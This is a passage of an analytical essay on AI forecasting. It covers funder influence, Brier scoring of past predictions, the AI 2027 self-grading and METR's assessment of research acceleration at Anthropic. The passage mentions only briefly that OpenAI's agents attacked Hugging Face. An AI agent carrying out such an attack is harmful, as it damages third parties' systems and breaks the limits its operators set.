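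Funders can also influence results by choosing the people and questions. Open Philanthropy staff helped recommend the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which probably affected which version of the worried view the sceptics heard. But Open Philanthropy's own reports on timelines reached different conclusions. The commenter from Russell's centre recalled one with much later dates than Cotra's, while Davidson's gave much earlier ones.

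### Following the funder without its money

Some of Open Philanthropy's influence had little to do with grants. The same commenter thought that parts of the community had deferred heavily to it, mostly because its staff were known for careful thinking. He told Yudkowsky that rationalists defer to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer. If he is right, a more diverse set of funders would not have ended the deference, because people would still have copied the thinkers they admired.

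Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's model shows that people can adopt a funder's method and reach a different forecast. He once called her report the best thing anyone had written on timelines, and thought everyone's forecasts should start from some version of it. He then went through her spreadsheet, changed each input to a value he considered more accurate, and by his own recollection got a median of about 2030, some twenty years before hers. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can produce either date. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

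Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, writing in *First Monday* in 2024, describe this kind of influence as part of a wider culture. They argue that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain AI safety by building its community and producing its knowledge at the same time. A student might find the field through a forum, get advice on entering it, and later win a prize that senior members judge. By then she has absorbed many of the field's assumptions without any funder asking her to. This could explain how a set of views spreads along with funding. It doesn't show whether those views are wrong, since medical students also learn their profession's assumptions from people who control their careers.

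Funders can also affect which forecasts reach politicians. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows working on AI and other technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. A fellowship programme can make one group's concerns much more familiar in Washington without changing any researcher's estimate. To show that Horizon's programme had this effect, one would need to compare what offices with and without fellows later proposed.

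### Limits that nobody spells out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), avoids grants that could embarrass its founders, particularly grants to groups on the political right. He thinks Open Philanthropy couldn't tell applicants about these limits, because that might cause embarrassment too. Applicants had to guess, and a cautious organisation would avoid anything that might be off limits.

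The AI governance staff member agreed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but he thought Habryka's version was exaggerated. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and struggled to find enough good ones rather than the money to fund them. Habryka doubted this, partly because he thought people who expected a refusal would never have applied.

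Both men agree that a limit existed but disagree about its size. The limit concerned politics and reputation, and neither claimed that Good Ventures had turned anyone down because of their timeline. Still, Habryka's point about guessing would apply to forecasts too. Unclear rules can affect people who were never at risk of being turned down, whereas a narrow, published rule affects only those who break it. Such effects are hard to detect from a list of grants.

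More donors would help, provided they are independent of one another. Coefficient Giving says that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, his own new grant programme, which is expected to give away about $20 million in its first year. But its initial backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures.

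## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed, no matter who paid for it. Most forecasts about advanced AI haven't reached their dates, so nobody can yet score a p(doom) or a median forecast of 2040. But forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions since 2022, about test scores, company revenue and mathematics, and enough of these have resolved to compare some of the forecasters.

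### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. Their Brier score was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). A group of experts gave it 8.6% and scored 0.84. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

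The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 over many of them, while one who says 100% will average 0.30. But a single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

Even with many questions, people disagree about what counts as a good score. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, reviewed its record on AI after a critic called its performance on yes-or-no questions "near chance". Metaculus objected that a Brier score of 0.207 is not the same as a coin flip. A forecaster who says 71% about things that happen 71% of the time would get about the same score, which is only a little better than guessing. Metaculus also said its users did better on questions that ask for a number or a date.

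### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend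 would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

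| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. If the questions were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios, and the first three results would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. Including the Olympiad would raise this to about 65 to 1.

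But the questions are closely related, since all of them depend on how quickly language models improved. Suppose an expert gave very fast improvement a 25% chance and a superforecaster gave it 10%, and that all three test results would follow from very fast improvement and none from slower improvement. The expert has then given all three results together a 25% chance and the superforecaster 10%, so the three results favour the expert by only 2.5 to 1, the same as any one of them would alone. The real figure is somewhere between 2.5 and 17, probably towards the lower end.

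The climate questions are another reason to be cautious about the experts' lead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about their own subject in years when optimism about it happened to be right.

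### Tests, revenue and mathematics since 2025

A later survey drew on people much closer to the AI safety community. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter or on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

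| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
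| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI test scores well, but they expected only about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Many also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench, so forecasters were slightly too cautious there, but within only 58% of the ranges for revenue. They gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear risks from its models to "high". OpenAI did so, which gave them a Brier score of 0.49 on that question.

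The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters did worse at predicting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. Late in 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that four earlier models had together already solved three. Ability therefore improved less than the record score suggests, but the forecast was still much too low.

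In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed the panel's forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, that experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and that those who had been too optimistic were mainly the heads of AI companies. His own forecast for FrontierMath, which was higher than most of the panel's, was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had $100 billion by July.

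AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may take years to validate it fully, but if it holds up, the survey's median was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters that summer still gave it only a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

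Some cautious forecasts about AI have been right, however. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there haven't been any. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included several of his own that look bad.

METR's November report surprised researchers who study AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was higher, but its range started at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, so his forecast may still prove right.

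### Yudkowsky against Cotra and Christiano

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Yudkowsky thought this was much too late, but he has never published a comparable forecast. In 2017, though, he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived then may have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the child would start in about September 2028.

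A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* treated these two remarks as a median forecast of 2028 to 2030. To make Cotra's forecast comparable, the commenter guessed that she would have said 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy by itself. By the commenter's reckoning, Yudkowsky's forecast will have been better if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra's if it arrives later. The commenter gave a 55% chance that it arrives before 2037, which put Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

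The choice of 2037 matters a lot, and the commenter didn't explain it. If we measure errors in years, the forecasts of 2029 and 2056 are equally wrong when the true date is about 2042. We could instead measure how many times too long or too short each predicted wait was, counting from 2020. Those waits are 9 and 36 years, so the forecasts are equally wrong when the true wait is 18 years, which gives 2038.

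Yudkowsky and the commenter also argued over whether the remarks should count. The commenter accepted that both were partly jokes, but thought it unfair to hold a long report against Cotra while excusing someone who only ever joked about dates. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" can be better than saying a lot of things that are wrong. He had told Cotra that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was mistaken, her dates were too late. The commenter answered that someone who keeps attacking late dates and hardly ever attacks early ones is making a forecast, even if he doesn't admit it.

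Yudkowsky deserves credit for claiming that Cotra's dates were too late, because the claim was clear, he made it in advance, and in 2022 Cotra herself moved her median to about 2040. The other remarks are much harder to score. The tweet contains no probability, and the bet combines a date with a prediction of extinction. If an AI able to kill everyone arrives in 2029 but doesn't do so, Yudkowsky will lose the bet even though he was right about the timing.

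Alexander's later review of Cotra's report, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computation would fall, but greatly underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed for training. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between training becoming 3.7 times more efficient and 243 times more efficient. She based her estimate on a fairly easy image-recognition task for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

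Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed much more precisely about the Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did win gold, which neither of them had expected. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, with a Brier score of at most 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). He had given the result at least twice the probability Christiano did. If you had been undecided about which of them understood AI progress better, a ratio of two to one should move you from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. That is a modest change, and it has no bearing on whether he is right about extinction.

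### *AI 2027*, graded by the people who wrote it

Few forecasters make their work as easy to check as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*. The group graded the scenario's first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), giving each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and at that rate a year of progress in the scenario takes roughly 18 months.

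| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how you combine the predictions. A simple average of the 15 individual scores is 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The project preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what AI can do. The score for METR's time horizon is 1.04 if you compare reality with what the model implied, or 0.66 if you compare it with the graph the project published, which contained an error.

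The authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up research also scored badly. One of them wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start, and less because the help had grown slowly. The authors graded themselves, but they chose the less flattering average and published the spreadsheet.

Later evidence is even harder to combine into a single grade. By October 2026 Todd put AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and he counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he had looked at. Yet it forecast revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was running at about $65 billion. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. But *The Most Important Charts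 in AI are Wrong* found that AI succeeds on 80% of real tasks only when they are up to about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google. By that measure, the scenario expected AI to complete tasks more than a hundred times too long.

*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, may have underestimated the pace of research, and greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can do reliably at work. AI may be speeding up research by doing a great many short tasks, but in the scenario research speeds up because AI can do long projects alone. If the acceleration is real and has a different cause, the forecast was partly right, but for the wrong reason.

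Treating the scenario's dates as its authors' best guess isn't entirely fair, because their timelines were already longer when they published it. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said the dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

Metaculus's median dates for AGI have at times moved later, which doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were failing, because a consistent forecaster's median can move later too. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median is always about ten years away, so in 2020 she says 2030, and in 2025, if AGI hasn't arrived, she says 2035 without having changed her mind. You can catch a mistake only by looking at how much probability she gave to the years that have passed.

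### The wall that didn't come, and the AGI that didn't either

Some sceptics predicted that AI would soon stop improving. In an open letter to Steven Pinker, Alexander collects three examples from Pinker's own writing. In 2019, around the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, Pinker doubted that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would stop making simple mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4, released the following year, could do this easily. In 2023 he again doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander was trying to embarrass an opponent and chose the quotations himself, but all three predictions underestimated how much later models would improve.

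In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

The list of people who expected too much is equally long. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews forecasts for that year. It grades Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, McLau was wrong by only about nine months, and Todd's 7% for a later deadline will score 0.86, more than twice as bad, because he greatly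 underestimated the chance of such a result.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold came true. The misses included Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Todd's more favorable finding, that company heads were only a little too optimistic, allows for lateness. He thinks you'd have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. A forecaster who misses every deadline can still be more useful than one who expected the same thing decades later.

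### What a good record can't show

So far, short-run accuracy hasn't shown whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the tournament's organisers hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate people were about as worried as everyone else. We therefore can't use near-term accuracy to judge whether the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20%, from the later adversarial collaboration, is nearer the truth.

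One reason is that people have measured forecasting skill over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period almost a hundred times as long as 300 days. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run ones. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to score them if they came true.

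Many claims about AI are also too vague to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary" will have happened and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". But the Hugging Face attack scared a lot of people, and METR thinks AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at one company, so the critic and his opponents could both claim to have been right. *AI 2027* is also vague in places. One reader complained that it never defined how often a "frequently" updated model changes. The most important part of the scenario, whether the models are aligned, is also the hardest to check. Another reader pointed out that people can strictly grade predictions about test scores and revenue, but can't do the same for the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

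People also remember hits better than misses. Kokotajlo's reputation owes a lot to his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that "he got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. The post is still remarkable, but if a hundred people each guess at five events that each have a 50% chance of happening, about three of them will get all five right by luck, and those three are the ones we will hear about. To know how much the post tells us about Kokotajlo's skill, we'd need to see the other scenarios people wrote in 2021.

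### Does it help to know someone's camp?

On the questions that have resolved, how soon forecasters expect advanced AI has been a surprisingly poor guide to their accuracy. Epoch AI split people in the 2025 survey into those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the research-related tests, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Cotra, whose 2050 median had become a standard example of excessive caution, came third out of 421.

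The comparison is limited because nearly everyone in the survey expected such machines by 2040, so it included few people who think like Narayanan and Kapoor. More importantly, the camps don't disagree about test scores. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil expected similar improvements on tests but drew very different conclusions from them, because Erdil thinks a high score is much weaker evidence that AI can do the job. Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, since even forecasters with short timelines expected far too little revenue, but the absence of any large effect on employment supports it.

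How people made their forecasts seems to have mattered more. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend beat most individual forecasters. In the 2025 survey, people who underestimated AI's hacking scores often reasoned that the test sounded hard, without looking at how fast scores were rising. Todd attributes many of his errors to hedging. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

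Forecasters who follow a trend still have to choose the right one, and Cotra followed a trend from the wrong task. Forecasters can also follow the latest data point too closely. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast for the end of 2025 rose from well below the eventual result to somewhat above it.

Astral Codex Ten gives two possible explanations for why good forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Forecasters usually do best when they start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. Reasoning from a big idea usually works less well, but in AI, people who trusted the idea that models would keep improving as companies made them larger did better than people who started from history. The normal rules of forecasting may fail in AI. Or good forecasters may have been unlucky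 once, when something they were right to consider unlikely happened, and every test score since 2022 reflects that same piece of bad luck. In that case, their usual methods should start working again.

The evidence so far can't separate these explanations, because it covers only one period, in which AI improved quickly throughout. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress now looks like a good forecaster, whether their reasons were good or bad. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

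## Does a forecaster's employer or social circle make the forecast less reliable?

Readers who can't check a forecast or the forecaster's record on similar questions often ask who pays the forecaster. This is reasonable, because a statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false.

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at a company. An executive who is about to sell shares in the company tells you it has, and so does a critic who has spent years telling subscribers that AI is useless for research. The executive would probably say this whether or not it was true, but the critic would hate to say it and would hardly ever do so if it were false.

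| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Your estimate if they say it | Your estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, who gains | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Critic, who loses | 40% | 4% | 81% | 21% |

The fourth column comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the claim if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. The ratio is 1.5 for the executive and 10 for the critic. You multiply your starting odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio.

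The executive's claim is weak evidence, but it still makes what he says more likely to be true. A claim by someone with a stake in it is evidence for the opposite only if that person is more likely to make it when it is false. This is rare, so people who hear a company boast and conclude the opposite are overcorrecting. The executive's silence would be much stronger evidence than his claim, because he had every reason to speak.

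A person's employer and social circle matter little if you can check the claim yourself. In November 2026 Mother Jones reported that a mathematician employed by Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. The mathematician's salary is nearly irrelevant because other mathematicians can go through the proof line by line, which nobody can do with a forecast for 2035.

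### Belief, hiring and publication

An employer can affect the forecasts you hear in three ways, and only the first involves anyone believing something because it is convenient.

People can be sincere and still biased. In METR's trial, AI tools slowed programmers down, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster, even though they had no product to sell. Employees of an AI company have the same difficulty judging their own speed, and they also have shares and professional pride at stake.

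Hiring can make researchers at AI companies differ from other researchers without changing anyone's mind. If 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years, and AI companies hire 40% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800, the companies end up with 80 of each. Half of their researchers then expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of the whole group. That gap isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, because hiring alone produced it. In reality, the companies' staff also see unreleased models, so some of the gap between them and academics may come from better evidence, and a survey can't separate that from the effect of hiring.

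An organisation can mislead people by choosing which true statements to publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that the process also affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on something they can't publish. Readers would not know about projects that were never started for this reason.

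### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of this is relevant to METR's investigation of Anthropic, which persuaded many people in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion might be close. Outsiders have to trust much of the investigation without being able to check it.

Four METR researchers worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and interviewed staff about 15 times. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information. METR then gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and the company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, according to the long extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

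The best published evidence that the pace of AI progress has doubled is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

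METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check. He argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse.

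The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can see the index and argue about what it measures, but Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the faster pace. The conclusion about the cause matters more for forecasting an intelligence explosion, since a speed-up with some other cause wouldn't reinforce itself. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

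#### How independent was METR?

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free "tokens", the units in which they charge for using the models. The access is more valuable than the tokens. Anthropic compares outside evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank must admit its examiners, while no law required Anthropic to give METR access. Critics doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

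The researchers also had personal connections to Anthropic. During the project, the company offered one of the report's co-authors a job, which the co-author declined. METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. It said none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, though it had acknowledged in May that some had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. A METR staff member told Mother Jones that reducing such pressures was extremely important, and that this is why METR refuses the laboratories' money and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

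How much these ties should worry us depends on which way they would bias the findings, and for METR's report that isn't obvious. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* called possibly the biggest offering ever. Investors might like to hear that the company's research had doubled in speed. But the same finding suggested that Anthropic had reached a danger threshold in its own safety policy, in the middle of a public argument about slowing AI down. METR's staff have leanings too, since people join because they worry about dangerous AI, and evidence of acceleration makes their work look more important. But the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't just finding what they were looking for.

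METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a document from August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original, which covered the document as METR first received it. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before any later exchange with the company.

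METR's staff disagree with each other in public too. Anthropic had said publicly that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. He noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had. An organisation that required its staff to agree in public, or worried mainly about pleasing Anthropic, would be unlikely to publish such caveats.

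These are good signs but not proof. The remaining doubt is more about METR's ability to interpret what it saw than about its honesty. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. METR also warned that it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Changing or removing METR's pay would not fix either problem.

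#### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported far larger productivity gains. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system, users of its most capable unreleased model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

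Cotra reached a similar number in a different way. An AI system's overall capability depends on computing power and on how efficiently researchers use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Improving efficiency takes experiments as well as researchers' labour, and experiments need chips. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in efficiency grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raised this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

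The match between 10 and 12 adds little evidence, because Cotra's calculation would have been compatible with many poll results. She stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the conclusion outsiders can't check.

#### OpenAI's quieter result

By comparison, OpenAI's report later that month found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress, even though, according to Mother Jones, many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

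OpenAI had reasons to report either a large or a modest acceleration in its research. A large one would fit its public statement that it may fully automate AI research by 2028, so a modest result looks like the critic's testimony in the table. But OpenAI was also under pressure to slow down after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a company whose research is barely accelerating has less reason to pause. Anthropic also had conflicting interests, so guessing at motives doesn't tell us which company to believe.

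METR's report came from outsiders, but nobody else can see their best evidence. OpenAI's report had richer data, but the company was measuring itself and choosing what to release. Both reports could be right, because the companies have different models and may use them differently. An outside team with METR's access and OpenAI's openness would help most. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, which will be more useful if it includes some of the evidence METR had to leave out.

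### Epoch AI, OpenAI and Mechanize

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

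The secrecy was a failure, because had they known, the contributors might have refused to take part and readers would have treated the 25% with more caution. But the secrecy doesn't show that the score was false. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The released version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have used more computation in its own test, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. The result does show that Epoch AI was willing to publish a score well below its funder's.

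That same month Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. This offended people who had thought of Epoch as part of the safety effort. One forum member suggested that the founders wanted to work on an exciting project without fearing the consequences, and so had convinced themselves that timelines were long.

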